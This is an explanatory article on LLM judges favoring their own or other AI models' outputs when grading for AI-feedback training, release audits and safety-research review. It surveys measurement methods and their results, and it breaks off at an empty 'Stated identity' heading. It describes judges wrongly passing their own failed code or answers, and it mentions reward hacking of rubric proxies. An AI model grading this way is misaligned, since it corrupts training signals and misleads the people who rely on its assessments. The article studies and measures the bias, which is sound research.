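# Self-favoring and AI-favoring judgment in AI-feedback training and automated alignment research

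## How AI systems came to grade AI systems, and why bias could matter

Self-favoring judgment is a language model's tendency to grade its own text, or text from closely related models, higher than the text merits. AI-favoring judgment is the broader tendency to grade text written by any AI model higher than comparable human text. These biases could matter because AI developers routinely act on the grades. They use language models to score another model's answers during training, to test new models before release, and to review research on whether AI systems are safe. A language model that does any of this work is called a *judge*.

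Suppose a user asks why bread dough rises, and an AI judge grades two answers that are equally correct and complete. Answer A opens with a one-line summary, lists the causes in bullet points and closes with an offer of more detail. Answer B makes the same points in two plain paragraphs. The judge would have written something very like A itself, so it may give A a higher grade even though both answers deserve the same one.

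### How a reward signal trains a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this objective differs from helping a user. Their paper describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions, and that method is still the easiest introduction to the subject.

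Next-word prediction lacks a *reward signal*, a number that rates each answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a scoring procedure returns this number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The cycle repeats many thousands of times. The score is the algorithm's only information about quality, so the algorithm reinforces whatever raises the score, whether or not it makes the answers better.

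For InstructGPT the numbers came from people, at one remove. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Labelers then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. The reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. For each pair in which labelers preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, training reduces the loss

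$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The upshot is that the gap between two scores comes to represent the log odds that a labeler prefers one answer to the other. If labelers split evenly over pairs like A and B, the gap is zero. If they choose the A-like answer 60 percent of the time, the gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, in favor of A's style.

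Reinforcement learning then trains the model to maximize

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{0}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gave it before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Because the reward model only approximates the labelers' judgments, training without the penalty can produce answers that score well but aren't good.

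Human ratings are not a neutral baseline. Ouyang and colleagues said that their procedure fits a model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

### From human ratings to AI feedback

Human labels are expensive, and a training run of this kind typically needs tens of thousands of them. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at the AI company Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without collecting any human labels on which answers were harmful. Instead, people supplied 16 short written principles, called the "constitution", and a few worked examples.

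The method has two phases. In the first, a model answers a prompt designed to draw out harmful content, criticizes its own answer against one of the principles, and rewrites it. After several such rounds per prompt, the team trains a model on the rewritten answers. In the second phase, that model produces two answers to each new prompt, and a *feedback model* receives the prompt, both answers and a randomly drawn principle, and has to choose between the answers. The team records the probability it gives each answer and trains a reward model (the paper calls it a preference model) on those probabilities. The rest of the procedure is the same as with human feedback. The final data mixture contained 182,831 AI-labeled comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human-labeled ones for helpfulness.

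Suppose the same set-up were applied to the two bread answers, with a principle about clarity in place of harmlessness, and the feedback model gave A a probability of 0.6. That 0.6 would enter the training data unchanged, without any person reading the pair. The reward model would learn the same margin of 0.41 as it would from labelers who split sixty to forty. In a variant where the feedback model reasoned in writing before it answered, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the team got better results by clamping them to between 40 and 60 percent. As a side effect, the clamp limits how much any single biased verdict can contribute.

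*AI feedback* is the general name for training signals (scores, preferences or critiques) that a model produces instead of a person. It differs less from earlier practice than it sounds, since the immediate reward in human-feedback training also comes from a model, as Bai and colleagues observed. The two methods differ in whose judgments that model has learned to copy. Bai and colleagues also wrote that a drawback of their own approach was "further automating (and quite possibly obscuring) decision making".

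For some tasks, developers can do without judgment. *RubricHub* (2026) describes the rise of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the signal comes from an objective test, such as whether a program passes its unit tests or the answer to a math problem is right. These tests are *external checks*, meaning evidence of quality that does not depend on a model's judgment. Most questions, including the one about bread, have no such test.

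Developers therefore turned to judges for open-ended questions. The crudest way is to ask a judge for a mark from 1 to 10 and use the mark as the reward. *Rubric grading* gives the judge more structure. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, attach to each prompt its own list of 7 to 20 criteria, each with a weight. A judge decides for every criterion whether the answer meets it, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

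$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds it met and 0 if not. In their experiments an essential criterion weighs 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and the avoidance of a known pitfall 0.9.

A rubric for the bread question might require that the answer name carbon dioxide from yeast as the cause (essential), explain that gluten traps the gas (important), be easy to follow (optional) and avoid false claims (pitfall). The weights add up to 2.9. Both answers meet every criterion, so both should receive 1.0. But if the judge finds only its own style easy to follow, B loses 0.3 and receives 2.6/2.9, or about 0.90. The rubric leaves less room for bias, since a judge can hardly deny that B mentions carbon dioxide, but bias can still affect the vaguest criterion, whether the answer is easy to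 follow. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a looser version in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall mark. The model then weighs the criteria internally, which makes bias harder to trace to any one of them.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a variant of the formula with negative weights for undesirable properties and describes the result as a proxy objective. That description is right because the reward measures which properties the judge marked as present.

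Models often write the grading rubrics as well as apply them. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o drafted the criteria from reference answers, and GPT-4o-mini graded answers against them. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B, came from another company, Alibaba. Because such a judge is not grading its own work, a preference for its own style can matter only to the extent that the trained model's answers share that style or come to share it.

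Much of the appeal of AI grading is its low cost. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash graded a small Qwen model's answers against about seven expert-curated criteria per prompt, and the grading for 50 training steps cost about $12. The paper notes that rewards from this kind of grading can be inspected, but that no program can verify them. Although much depends on the choice of judge, *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that work on rubric training consistently treats that choice as a fixed implementation detail and usually uses a single model.

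### Three roles for a judge

The largest AI developers now use AI systems to supply rewards in training. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it wrote that Claude uses the document to construct training data, including "rankings of possible responses", and that this data can help train future versions of Claude. If one Claude model ranks answer A over answer B, a later one may learn to write like A. The feedback is more direct in self-rewarding training, where a single model both writes the answers and grades them.

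Judges also assess other models. Before releasing a model, Anthropic runs an automated behavioral audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an unofficial summary of the method as of April 2026, describes about 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 scenarios written by people. In each session, an investigator model plays the user, makes up the results of the target model's actions and can rewind the conversation to try another line. A separate judge model then scores the target on roughly 30 dimensions of safety, honesty and character. In July 2026, Anthropic used scores from this audit to compare its new Claude Opus 5 with three earlier Claude models. As with the bread answers, if two models behave equally well, the judge might favor the one that explains its refusals in the words the judge would have used.

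The last role is evaluating safety research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophe through misalignment (acting on aims their developers did not intend), and includes a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Anthropic included a similar review of the alignment assessment in a May 2026 system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. Models have also begun to produce safety research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), copies of Claude proposed, ran and analyzed experiments. A model may therefore soon have to judge two equally sound studies, one of them by a copy of itself.

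### The argument that the bias matters

The case for concern is an argument with four premises.

1. Judges favor certain authors: themselves, related models, or AI systems in general.
2. The favor exceeds the merit of the work.
3. The biased verdicts shape training or decisions.
4. No external check removes the error.

If all four premises hold, training and decisions move toward the favored authors' habits and away from quality. This can happen even if the judge has no motive and doesn't identify the author, because a preference for bulleted lists is enough. Each premise can fail independently, and the argument fails in any setting where one does. The later sections compare the premises with experimental results.

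The opening premise, at least, is easy to test. A researcher can show the judge many pairs like the bread answers, each in both orders to rule out a habit of picking whichever answer comes first. If the judge splits evenly, the premise fails.

Bias is harder to distinguish from merit. If beginners really do follow the bulleted version more easily, A earned its higher grade and the judge was right to pick it. The example rules this out by assuming that the answers are equally good, but we can't assume that about real answers. A very capable model will often write the better answer and, if it judges fairly, should often prefer its own. Showing that a judge favors an answer more than it deserves requires a measure of quality that does not come from that judge.

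Whether a biased verdict has any effect depends on how it is used. Reinforcement learning relies on differences between scores for the same prompt. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, had the model in training write 16 answers to each prompt and used an algorithm that scores each answer relative to the others. If all 16 answers look like A, the judge's bonus raises every score equally and cancels out. If half look like A and half like B, and all are equally good, the bonus is the only difference the model can learn from. In a release decision, a small bonus changes the outcome only if the model is near the threshold. A review that a company commissions after making the decision can't affect it, whether or not the review is biased.

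The remaining option is an external check. For a program, a test suite can overrule a judge that favors the coding style. The bread answers need an expert, but a baker who reads one pair in a hundred can reveal a consistent bias, which the developer can then correct for. Adding a second AI judge is cheaper, and *Autorubric* reports a regrade of this kind, in which an OpenAI model graded new answers from the model before and after training. A second judge can expose a bias that only the first one has, but if both are biased toward A, their agreement is not evidence that A is better.

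Outside testing needs the same scrutiny. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 cites external testing to support the company's finding that the model remains far from able to replace its research staff. Such testing is a strictly external check only to the extent that no other model did the scoring. Strict checks are hardest to obtain in safety research. No unit test can verify a claim that a model will not cause a catastrophe, and experts can judge the reasoning behind the claim long before anyone can observe whether it was true.

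## What counts as favoring one's own work

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above others' outputs, whether or not they are better. Some of it is merited, since a capable model often writes the better answer. *Unmerited self-preference* is the part that remains after accounting for the outputs' quality. Estimates of its size differ enormously, largely because researchers compare judges against different baselines.

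### Measuring the excess

Suppose a judge compares its own answer with a rival model's answer on 100 questions. An answer key shows that the judge's answer is better in 60 pairs and worse in 40. The judge picks its own answer in 75 pairs, including 18 where the rival's answer is better.

The simplest measure is the raw win rate $W$, the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer. Here it is 75 percent. Alone, it is a poor measure of bias, because even a perfect judge would have a win rate of 60 percent against this rival and perhaps 95 percent against a much weaker one.

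Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore subtract what the answers deserve. Their *DBG score*, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge, is

$$\text{DBG} = W - W^{*},$$

where $W^{*}$ is the win rate that a trusted reference, the gold judgment, gives to the same answers. In the example the answer key supplies the gold judgment, and the DBG score is 75 − 60 = 15 points.

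Another approach considers only the pairs in which the judge's own answer is worse. The judge picks its own answer in 18 of these 40 pairs, an error rate $E$ of 45 percent.

The DBG score and the error rate are linked by a formula in Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. It splits the excess into credit that the judge's answers did not earn and merit that the judge missed:

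$$W - W^{*} = (1 - W^{*})\,E \;-\; W^{*} M.$$

$M$ is the share of the judge's deserved wins that it awards to the rival. Our judge picked its own answer in 57 of the 60 cases where that answer deserved to win, so $M$ is 3/60, or 5 percent. The formula then gives 0.40 × 0.45 − 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.18 − 0.03 = 0.15.

Because of the minus sign, errors in opposite directions cancel. If the judge had also rejected 18 of its 60 better answers, its DBG score would be zero even though 36 of its 100 verdicts were wrong. The error rate would still be 45 percent, but it would not count those 18 rejections.

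### What an answer deserves

Both measures need a ground truth, but open-ended requests have no answer key, so Chen and colleagues used the majority vote of three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). They tested judges from other model families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma) so that none of the three voting models would be grading its own answers. They sampled 500 items from each of three datasets: general requests, German-to-English translation, and questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods. Each judge compared every pair of answers in both orders.

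One of their results shows why the subtraction matters. On general requests, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct picked its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3 percent of the time. The gold judges picked Qwen's answers 54.5 percent of the time, so by this measure Qwen slightly underrated its own work. Llama picked Qwen's answers in only 50.0 percent of the same pairs, so comparing just the two models' judgments could wrongly suggest that Qwen favored itself. At the other extreme, Llama-3.1-8B without instruction training had a DBG score of 25.6 points when paired with a model of similar size.

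The gold judges matched people's preferences more closely overall than on individual pairs. Chen and colleagues had people compare 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. People preferred the larger model's answer in 63 percent of the pairs and the gold judges preferred it in 66 percent, but people and gold judges agreed on only 74 percent of individual pairs. An average can still be accurate with that much disagreement, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The error rate $E$ is more sensitive to disagreement, since it depends on knowing exactly which pairs the judge's answer should have lost.

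The size of a DBG score also depends on how close the two answers are in quality. Chen and colleagues model a judge's score as the answer's true quality plus a bonus $b$ for its own work. If $\delta$ is the quality gap between the two answers, a fair judge picks its own answer with probability $\sigma(\delta)$ and a biased one with probability $\sigma(\delta + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function again. A bonus of 0.41, the margin from the bread example, raises this probability from 50 percent to 60 percent when the answers are equally good, but only from 95 percent to about 97 percent when the judge's own answer is much better. A score near zero can therefore come from a large quality gap as well as from a fair judge, and scores from different pairings are hard to compare.

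### Questions the judge cannot answer

The 45 percent error rate may not be evidence of self-favoring, because all 40 pairs come from questions on which the judge, as a writer, did worse than its rival. A model that can't solve a math problem may also be unable to tell a right solution from a wrong one, and may then choose almost at random. Roytburg and colleagues liken this to a student whose trouble with open questions carries over to multiple choice. On such questions, the judge might choose a wrong answer just as often if another model had written it.

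To test this, they replaced the judge's losing answer with a stand-in, an answer by a different model that had also lost to the same rival answer. The excess on each question is

$$\Delta = s(x, y_J, y_R) - s(x, y_K, y_R),$$

where $s$ is the probability that the judge picks the first of the two answers over the second, $y_J$ is the judge's own answer, $y_R$ is the rival's and $y_K$ is the stand-in. The judge wrote neither answer in the second comparison, so that comparison gives the error rate to expect without any self-preference.

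Suppose our judge picks the stand-in in 40 percent of such cases. Then 16 of its 18 wrong picks would have happened whoever wrote the answer. The other 2, out of the original 100 pairs, are specific to its own work and account for only 5 of the 45 points. The DBG score is still 15 points, because it doesn't measure how the judge treats other models' mistakes.

Roytburg and colleagues added this control to four earlier experimental designs, including Chen and colleagues', and reran them on 37,448 queries from nine datasets. They report that, on average, the judges' general unreliability on hard questions accounted for 89.6 percent of the self-preference that the original methods had measured.

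That figure needs careful reading. It averages percentage reductions, and a reduction can exceed 100 percent when a judge picks the stand-in more often than its own answer. If we set aside the news-summary datasets, where the control behaved oddly, judges picked their own losing answers about 39 percent of the time, and the average excess over the stand-ins was about 5 points. Individual judges were often far from the average:

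| Judge | Dataset | Picks own losing answer | Excess over stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | General requests | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | General requests | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General requests | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Multiple-choice knowledge | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Multiple-choice knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Competition math | 54.1% | 20.0 points |

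The smallest Qwen model shows the problem most clearly. It picked losing answers half the time, whether they were its own or another model's, as it would if it chose at random. Chen and colleagues had measured the same model against the same opponent, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and found a DBG score of 41.7 points. Both results can be right, because random choice gives a very weak model half the wins when it should win almost none. This badly inflates the model's score without any preference for its own answers. Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest error rate of the eight judges on general requests but, after the correction, the second-highest excess. A developer who chose a judge by its uncorrected error rate could easily pick the wrong one.

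A statistically significant excess remained in 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset. These included all six combinations that involved translation or truthfulness, where the excess ranged from 3 to 12 points. The excess was also significant for seven of eleven judges on multiple-choice knowledge and for seven of eleven on code. On competition math it was significant for only two of eleven judges, and the 20-point excess for Qwen2.5-72B is based on only 20 problems that the model got wrong.

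The control has its own weakness, because two answers can both lose to a third without being equally bad. On news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the stand-ins around 20 points more often than their own losing summaries. But GPT-4's stand-ins came from later models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, and may have been better summaries, so I would not read those results as evidence of bias against their own work. A stand-in that is better than the judge's own answer makes self-preference look smaller than it is, and a worse one makes it look larger. Roytburg and colleagues did find that the judges and the models that wrote the stand-ins had similar win rates overall, with a correlation of about 0.85.

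On multiple-choice questions, a judge can look like it prefers its own work when it is only applying the same wrong answer consistently. If it wrongly settles on C, it will pick its own argument for C over a rival's argument for B, but reject a stand-in's argument for D. In one robustness check, Roytburg and colleagues kept only stand-ins that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over math, code and multiple-choice knowledge, an excess of 8 to 13 points remained for Llama-3.3-70B and the two largest Qwen models. For the other eight judges, it was zero or negative. This is some of the best evidence in the paper that a few judges favor something about their own text beyond its conclusion.

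### Self-preference on objective criteria

In all of these experiments, a judge chooses between two answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tests for favoritism in rubric grading, where yes-or-no decisions would seem to leave little room for it, at least when the criteria are objective. Twelve models from five developers each wrote answers and then graded all the models' answers, including their own.

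They began with two benchmarks where a program can determine whether an output is correct. IFEval consists of 541 prompts with mechanical instructions, such as a ban on commas. The team took 177 programming problems with 5,685 hidden unit tests from LiveCodeBench. For each test, the judge had to decide whether a given program passed.

For every judge $J$ and author $G$, the team computed an overestimation rate $O(J,G)$: among the criteria that $G$'s outputs really failed, the share that $J$ marked as met. A high rate for the judge's own outputs might only mean that the judge is lenient with everyone, so they divided by its average rate for unrelated models:

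$$\text{ratio} = \frac{O(J,J)}{\text{average of } O(J,G) \text{ over unrelated models } G}.$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The judge in our example, with error rates of 45 and 40 percent, would have a ratio of about 1.13. The denominator leaves out other models from the judge's own family, because favoring them would otherwise hide the judge's bias toward itself.

The headline finding is that a judge can be more than 50 percent more likely to wrongly pass a failed criterion when the output is its own, but the results behind it are very uneven. On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were significantly above it. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, which was based on 32 failed criteria, 7 of which GPT-5 had wrongly passed. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.48 to 2.53, so the true ratio could be well below 1.

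The evidence is much stronger on LiveCodeBench, where eight of the twelve judges had ratios significantly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly passed 30 percent of its own failed tests and 17 percent of those from unrelated models, a ratio of 1.78. The figures for GPT-5 were 38 percent and about 2 percent, a ratio of 20. That ratio is so large partly because GPT-5 was otherwise an excellent judge, with 97 percent of its verdicts correct, but a gap of 36 percentage points is still big. Qwen 3 235B and Gemma 3 12B showed no self-preference on the same tests.

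Pombal and colleagues also compared grading formats on IFEval. Self-preference was significantly worse when judges compared two outputs side by side than when they applied criteria or gave a single output an overall score. Criteria had no clear advantage over the overall score.

The team next used HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with 48,562 criteria written by people, many of which concern matters such as tone that no program can verify. They used a majority vote of five large models, one from each family, as the reference. They measured how far each judge's score for a model differed from the reference score, then subtracted that judge's average difference to remove general leniency. Gemma 3 4B raised its own score by 10.9 points out of 100, and GPT-5 raised its own by 4.6. Several judges did not favor themselves, and Gemma 3 12B lowered its own score by 2 points.

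Some of the 10.9 points may come from inaccurate judging rather than self-favoring. Gemma 3 4B was the least accurate judge on HealthBench, and a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones pulls every score toward the middle. That raises the scores of weak models, including its own, and lowers those of strong ones. It marked GPT-5, the strongest model, down by 12.5 points. But inaccuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the two Llama models had even lower reference scores than Gemma 3 4B and gained less than 2 points each from it, while the larger Gemma models gained 8.5 and 5.8.

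Confusion would have lowered the top model's score, so it did not produce GPT-5's 4.6-point bonus. But some of the bonus may be merit that the reference missed. The reference is a majority vote of five models that did not include GPT-5, which did about as well as the voters on HealthBench's own test for judges. A majority vote also reproduces any mistakes that the voters share. All twelve models failed the same few IFEval criteria, giving 60 failures to grade. On these, the five judges that are the largest in their families, including GPT-5, agreed with one another more than chance would predict. The correct verdict was always "failed", so they must have made some of the same errors.

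### Whether hard questions explain the rubric results

Pombal and colleagues' ratio compares a judge's errors on its own failures with its errors on other models' failures. This does not fully answer Roytburg and colleagues, because the two sets of failures are on different items. GPT-5 failed only 337 of the LiveCodeBench tests, while the unrelated models together failed 17,722 times, mostly on tests that GPT-5 could pass. A judge that can solve a problem can spot a broken program more easily, so the denominator of the ratio includes many cases that are easy to judge.

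Pombal and colleagues' data confirm that strong models' mistakes are harder to catch. About 65 percent of GPT-5's failed tests came from programs that the twelve judges, taken together, graded with less than 70 percent accuracy, compared with 19 percent for Gemma 3 4B.

They tried to remove this difference in three ways. On HealthBench, they recomputed each judge's ratio using only unrelated models whose answers were about as good as its own. GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.54 to 1.38, and Qwen 3 235B's fell from 1.12 to 0.95, which erased Qwen's apparent self-preference.

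On LiveCodeBench, they sorted the programs into bands by how accurately the twelve judges had graded them and recomputed the ratio within each band. GPT-5's ratio fell from 20 to between 7 and 15 in three of the bands, and to zero in the easiest one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio stayed above 1 in every band. This only partly answers the objection, which concerns the particular judge's own gaps, because a program that is hard for the average judge may not be hard for GPT-5.

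Their third check is very close to the stand-in test. Pombal and colleagues took only the tests that GPT-5 and one comparable model had both failed, and measured how often GPT-5 wrongly passed each program. On the 209 tests that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had both failed, GPT-5 passed its own program 5.5 times as often as Claude's (confidence interval 3.1 to 12.8). The ratio was 7 against gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's open-weights model, and 12 against Qwen 3 235B. On HealthBench, the same comparison gave ratios of 1.3 to 1.5. If GPT-5's errors came only from its trouble with the question, it should have wrongly passed both programs equally often. So the objection in its original form fails for GPT-5. They ran this comparison for no other judge, so the objection could still apply to the other judges' ratios.

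A narrower version of the objection still holds, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. Suppose GPT-5's program has a loop that stops one step early, and Claude's crashes on an empty input. GPT-5 missed the loop error when writing the program and may miss it again when judging it, while the crash is easy to spot. A copy of GPT-5 that gave no weight to authorship would produce the same ratio. One result fits this reading. When gpt-oss-120B was the judge, its ratio was 6 for its own failed tests and 9 for GPT-5's, so GPT-5's programs misled it more easily than its own did. That could be *family preference*, the favoring of related models' outputs, or GPT-5's bugs could be especially hard to see.

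To separate a blind spot from a preference, researchers would need programs by different authors that contain the same bug, much as Roytburg and colleagues used stand-ins with the same wrong answer. A model in training earns an unmerited reward for the bug in either case, but the distinction affects what a developer can do about the problem, because a judge that misses an error in its own reasoning will still miss it if the developer disguises the style of the text.

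## Why judges favor their own work, and which corrections act on which cause

Researchers have proposed four causes of self-preference, and each needs a different correction. Suppose again that a judge prefers bread answer A, the one most like its own writing. The judge may recognize A as its own text (self-recognition) or find A's wording easy to predict (familiarity). A may contain a mistake that the judge also makes (correlated error), or the prompt may name the judge as A's author (stated identity). Several causes can contribute to one verdict, and few experiments change one while holding the others fixed.

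### Self-recognition

*Self-recognition* is a model's ability to distinguish its own text from text by others. The claim that it causes self-preference goes back to Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 summarize 2,000 news articles. They showed each model its own summary beside one by another model or a person, with neither labeled, and asked in separate prompts which summary the model had written and which was better. Without special training, GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5 percent of the time. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries from people's but not from those of the GPT models.

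In the key experiment, the team changed this ability by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (giving the finished models a short round of extra training) on 500 examples of the authorship question. Both models then answered it correctly more than 90 percent of the time, and their self-preference also rose. Across the trained versions, the two scores had a nearly linear relationship, even when the team trained a model on articles from one source and tested it on articles from another.

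The effect does not seem to come from training having improved the summaries, because judges slightly preferred the summaries from before the training. The team also trained versions of the models on unrelated questions, such as which summary was longer or had more vowels, and these versions fit the same linear trend.

An intervention that moves both scores is better evidence of cause than a correlation between unmodified models, but it isn't proof, because the training may have changed more than recognition. The authorship and quality prompts had nearly the same form. Each gave an article and two summaries and told the model to answer "1" or "2". A model that has learned to give the number of its own summary in one prompt may do the same in the other. The training also made the models generally more confident in their answers, which can push both scores away from 50 percent together. The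 results for the vowel-counting versions fit this confidence explanation about as well as they fit the recognition hypothesis. Panickssery and colleagues wrote that their experiments support the causal hypothesis without fully validating it. They also had no independent measure of the summaries' quality, so some of the preference may have been merited.

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) looked for the same link using multiple-choice questions about long passages, for which an answer key was available. The models gave a short reason for each choice. In pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, judges tended to prefer the answers they identified as their own, with a correlation of 0.63.

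The correlation between self-recognition and self-preference has two possible explanations. Recognizing an answer as its own may lead a judge to prefer it, or agreeing with an answer may lead the judge both to claim it and to prefer it. The second is possible because a judge asked which answer it wrote can do well by picking the one it would choose now.

### Familiarity

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a paper that first appeared in 2024, proposed a cause that needs no recognition at all. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, based on what comes before it. *Perplexity* summarizes how well the model predicts the whole text:

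$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_i$ is the $i$-th of the answer's $N$ tokens and $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2. If it gives every token 1/4, the perplexity is 4. Since a model mostly writes tokens that it rates as probable, its own text usually has low perplexity for it.

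Wataoka and colleagues first compared judges with human voters on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5 percent of the time when they preferred its answer to a rival's, but only 42.5 percent of the time when they preferred the rival's. This 52-point gap was the largest among the eight judges. It probably overstates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88 percent of these pairs, so many of its few losses may have been close, and any judge makes more errors on close pairs.

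To test familiarity, the team sorted pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared each judge's choices with people's. Four of the six judges favored the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. The team then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. Four of the six judges chose their own answers about as often as they chose other answers with the same difference in perplexity. This suggests that those judges favored predictable text, and favored their own because it was predictable.

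The team could not obtain perplexity values for GPT-4, so the test excludes the judge with the largest measured bias. No one varied perplexity while keeping the rest of an answer the same. Predictable text may also be more conventional or easier to read, and a judge could be responding to either of those qualities instead.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to judges' preference for their own model family. Judges from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared answers from all four, and no judge saw its own text. The paper first compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. By this measure Qwen's bias was 16 points and Yi's was about zero, but the scores mostly reflected the quality of each family's answers. The paper then held the answers fixed and compared the judges. Qwen's answers won 7.6 points more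 support from the Qwen judge than from the other judges. The same difference was 7.6 points for Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama.

Text from the judge's own family was also much more predictable, with an average log-probability per token of −0.69 (a perplexity of about 2), compared with −1.38 (about 4) for other families' text. Once the statistical model included this difference, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell 61 percent, from 0.299 to 0.116. By contrast, a general measure of similarity in meaning and style did not predict the judges' choices.

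Awuni and colleagues point out that the 61 percent is not a causal share. Similar training may make two models' text predictable to each other and also give them the same opinions, and the calculation would credit some of the effect of those opinions to predictability. The result still supports familiarity as a large part of family preference, though probably not all of it, given the remaining 39 percent.

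### Correlated error

*Correlated error* means that two models make the same mistakes more often than their accuracy alone would predict. Suppose answer A included the false claim that yeast makes dough rise by releasing oxygen. A judge that had learned the same error would mark the claim correct regardless of who wrote it or how it was phrased.

The qualification about accuracy is needed because two very accurate models agree on most questions even if they have nothing else in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance. Their similarity measure is

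$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. For questions with $k$ options and models with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$,

$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{k-1}.$$

Suppose two models each get 70 of 100 four-option questions right. If they were unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 49 questions and both to choose the same wrong option on 3, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.52. Suppose they are actually both right on 60 questions and share a wrong option on 16. Then $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.76 and $\kappa$ is 0.24/0.48, or 0.5. Unrelated models would score 0, and models that always gave the same answers would score 1. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option, so two models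 that both split their probability between the same two options don't count as firmly disagreeing.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. The judges had no answer key and had to rely on their own knowledge. The team separately measured each model's similarity to each judge, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks.

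Much of that correlation arises because accurate models deserve high marks and also tend to resemble capable judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlations for individual judges to between 0.35 and 0.65, though all nine remained statistically significant. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rated its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B above the more accurate Llama-3.1-70B. It marked 71 percent of the small Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67 percent of the Llama model's, but on the multiple-choice versions the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

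Controlling for accuracy cannot establish that shared mistakes caused the high marks, because similar models may also write in similar ways. Some of the remaining correlation could therefore come from the judge's familiarity with the style. A causal test would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues describe as an open problem.

They also sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers, to see how similarity changes as models improve. On both benchmarks, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. If the trend continues, using a judge from another developer will reduce the bias less with each generation of models.

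Roytburg and colleagues found that judges are generally unreliable on hard questions, which adds noise to every author's grades. Correlated error instead favors authors that tend to make the same mistakes as the judge.

### Stated identity

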